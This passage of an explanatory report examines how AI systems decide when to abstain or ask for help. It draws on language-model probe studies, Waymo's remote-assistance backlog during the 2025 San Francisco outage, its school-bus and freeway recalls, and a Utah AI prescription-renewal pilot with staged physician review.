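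Transfer also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model was tested on new collections and kept about four fifths of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse on average than always guessing that label. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reported better transfer within mathematics, where a probe trained on either of two collections of problems beat all the baseline methods on the other.

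Nguyen and colleagues' small network also transferred to two new collections, where it improved decisions for all 12 models tested, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points, a little over half the gain on familiar collections. One new collection consisted of questions that require several steps, and the other included questions with no definite answer. The training data had contained both kinds, so the test involved new questions more than new reasons for abstaining.

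It is unclear whether these results apply to the largest current models. Vaddi and Vaddi found that transfer did not consistently improve between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range. For now, a company that adds a probe to a legal assistant would need to test the probe on legal questions with known answers, and probably retrain it on them. A general-purpose assistant would need such questions for every subject its users might raise.

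## Driverless cars and other systems in public use

The operator of a driverless car can decide in advance where and when the car will run, whereas a general-purpose assistant receives whatever its users type. The written conditions under which the car may run are called its operational design domain (ODD), and they can cover places, types of road, speeds and weather. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Its cars do all the driving, but only inside their ODD.

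### Rejection before the trip starts

An operational design domain (ODD) is a rejection rule that people apply before the car meets the conditions it excludes. If the ODD excludes snow, the company parks its cars when snow is forecast, so the software never has to judge whether it can drive in it. Regulators also help set these limits. *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map*, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), shows a larger area of Northern California that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that also let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars run.

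Restricting a system to approved conditions only works for conditions that somebody can check beforehand. A map can exclude a freeway, but it can't show that a school bus will stop on a permitted street tomorrow morning. The car itself has to deal with the bus, just as a drone confined to a mapped range still has to identify the objects inside it.

Waymo's cars can also reject a situation by stopping and sending a question to remote assistance, where a person looks at the scene and answers. This arrangement failed in nearly opposite ways in two episodes in late 2025.

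### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm before the car crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

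Waymo (2026) gave regulators more detail in a January filing. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first lights failed, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of those stops.

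The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, blocking firefighters on their way to two fires and delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

So the records confirm the overload but don't show how large it was. The 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or the average wait. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

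The software had a rule for dark traffic lights and usually applied it without help, so they were not an unknown class. The policy of asking for help when in doubt had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when dark lights, normally rare, became common across a third of a city.

### When rejections arrive together

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. The number of remote workers that a fleet keeps busy is

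$$\text{workers} = \frac{\text{cars} \times \text{minutes of help per request}}{\text{minutes between one car's requests}}$$

If 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every ten hours, they keep 1.7 workers busy on average. If each car needs a minute of help every ten minutes, they keep 100 workers busy.

Suppose the company employs ten workers, six times the average need. As long as cars request help independently of one another, more than ten will need it at the same moment for less than a minute a year in total. But suppose a power cut means that each car meets a junction where it needs help after every ten minutes of driving. All 1,000 cars send a request within the first ten minutes, and the ten workers answer about 100 of them, leaving 900 cars standing still. The queue stays at that length because the workers release ten cars a minute and another ten join, so each car waits about an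 hour and a half.

Neither the software nor the workers got worse in this example. A limit on false rejections, such as the 5% in conformal prediction, is an average over inputs, so the rejections can still arrive all at once.

Chow's rule has a similar gap because it assumes a fixed penalty for rejection. If a long queue of requests for help raises that penalty from a tenth of the penalty for a wrong decision to half of it, the confidence below which a car should request help falls from 90% to 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting help, which a single car can't observe.

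Waymo now gives its cars some of that information from outside. Staff get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told the city hearing that cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This seems sensible, since a dark light in a known blackout is very probably due to the outage.

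But the change in outage procedure also removes a check. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions during the outage, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop still has to detect the officer. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The recall may be unrelated to the change, but it concerns the kind of scene in which a confirmation would have been useful.

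Hiring more remote assistance workers would not remove the problem either. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't reach anyone. Some stalled cars also blocked other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

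### Cars that stopped for the bus and then drove on

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus but then set off again too early. This suggests that the software did treat the scene as one needing caution, at least at first.

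Waymo designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car on. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to this error, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

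A better familiarity score would probably not have helped. A school bus is a familiar object, and the cars responded to it correctly at first, then applied the wrong rule.

The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

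In this case the software correctly flagged the input, and the person made the mistake. Such human mistakes make up a larger share of errors as rejection improves. Suppose a fleet's cars refer 95% of the scenes they can't handle to remote workers, the workers answer 98% of the referrals correctly, and the cars mishandle every scene they don't refer. The fleet then mishandles 6.9% of these scenes, and the workers cause 1.9 percentage points of that. If the cars refer 99% instead, the total falls to about 3%, and the workers cause two thirds of that.

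In November 2026, the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. School districts had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Both accounts could be true if later updates or better remote answers solved the problem in the spring.

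### Floods and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 mostly concern roads that a car should not have entered.

| Date | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until cars had better information about closures |
| 20 April | An empty car detected floodwater that might be impassable on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going | Excluded places and times with a high risk of such floods |
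| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes | Restricted freeway driving until June, when it updated the software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven closed-lane incidents | Stopped all freeway trips |

The flood is the clearest case of a warning that did not lead to a rejection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected the danger but slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, but did not change how the cars responded to floodwater. The operator was therefore rejecting roads because the software had failed to do so.

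The freeway cases are harder to interpret because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May incidents: the software did not recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Only the first is a failure to notice. The June update addressed both, and Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, but the incidents started again in the autumn.

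California's DMV then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. Avoiding freeways altogether is a very coarse form of rejection, because it prevents every closed-lane incident there but also gives up all the trips the cars would have completed safely.

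Several of these errors came in clusters, with five of the Phoenix events on one day and all seven Bay Area cars on another. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closed ramp, whereas human drivers are more likely to differ. Shared software also means that one early report can protect the whole fleet if somebody acts on it before the next car arrives.

This list shows that Waymo widened its domain to include situations its cars could not handle reliably, and that it found this out on public roads. It does not show that rejection gets worse as the service area grows, because a fleet that covers more roads will have more incidents even if its error rate per mile stays the same. The number of cars covered by the recalls also rose, from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026.

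### What official records leave out

Public records cover some outcomes much better than others.

| Outcome | How it reaches the record |
|---|---|
| The car accepts a situation it can't handle and hits something | Crash report |
| The car accepts such a situation and nothing happens | Only if a camera, a police officer or the company catches it |
| The car rightly stops and asks for help | Counted as a stoppage if it lasts two minutes, otherwise usually not at all |
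| The car stops and asks when it had no need to | The same |

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns unfamiliar situations that a system accepts without causing harm. School buses are an exception because many carry cameras that film vehicles that pass them, which let Austin's schools document 19 violations. Few other road hazards carry cameras. Even with buses, the first event that Waymo traced to its software error drew no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

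A low crash rate doesn't show that a car reliably recognizes unfamiliar situations. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is important evidence about overall safety, but the cars could still have misjudged many scenes in which nobody happened to be in the way.

Correct rejections are nearly as hard to count. California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's total was 1,593, a figure the company at first claimed was confidential. Waymo objects to the definition because nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each case. The company is right, so the stops can't be divided into justified and needless ones.

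The records also omit how many situations the cars handled correctly. The 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be a 1% error rate if Waymo's cars had met 2,500 stopped buses there, and a 0.01% rate if they had met 250,000. California publishes how often safety drivers take control during test drives, in reports such as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), but those are rejections by a human driver, whom a driverless taxi doesn't have.

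### Prescription renewals in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah deliberately uses a narrow domain and also checks decisions that the software does not flag as uncertain. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans, so every renewal relies on an earlier decision that the patient needs the drug.

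Supervision decreases in stages. Physicians review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients, then after the fact for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a first stage of 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by checks on a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions.

These rules limit what the system may do, but a patient may have developed an illness since the last appointment that makes a familiar drug dangerous. The system looks for such warning signs and refers any problem it finds to a clinician, but it can miss one. A hypothetical system that wrote new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams would have a similar weakness. The list would limit the harm from a mistake, but a patient could still have a rash that only looks like acne.

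The physicians' review covers this risk better than remote assistance does for cars, because it doesn't depend on the software flagging a case as uncertain. In the first two stages, physicians see the output for every patient, including any for whom the system was confident but wrong. Delay also usually does less harm, because many renewals can wait until the next day and a backlog of them doesn't block ambulances.

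These samples are small, though. If physicians found no mistakes among the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a mistake, the limit would be 0.24%. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the system overlooks, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients has it and a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 does. If none of the first 1,250 has it, the first patient who does would arrive when only a sample of prescriptions is checked.

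If the system then made ten mistakes without noticing any of them, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time.
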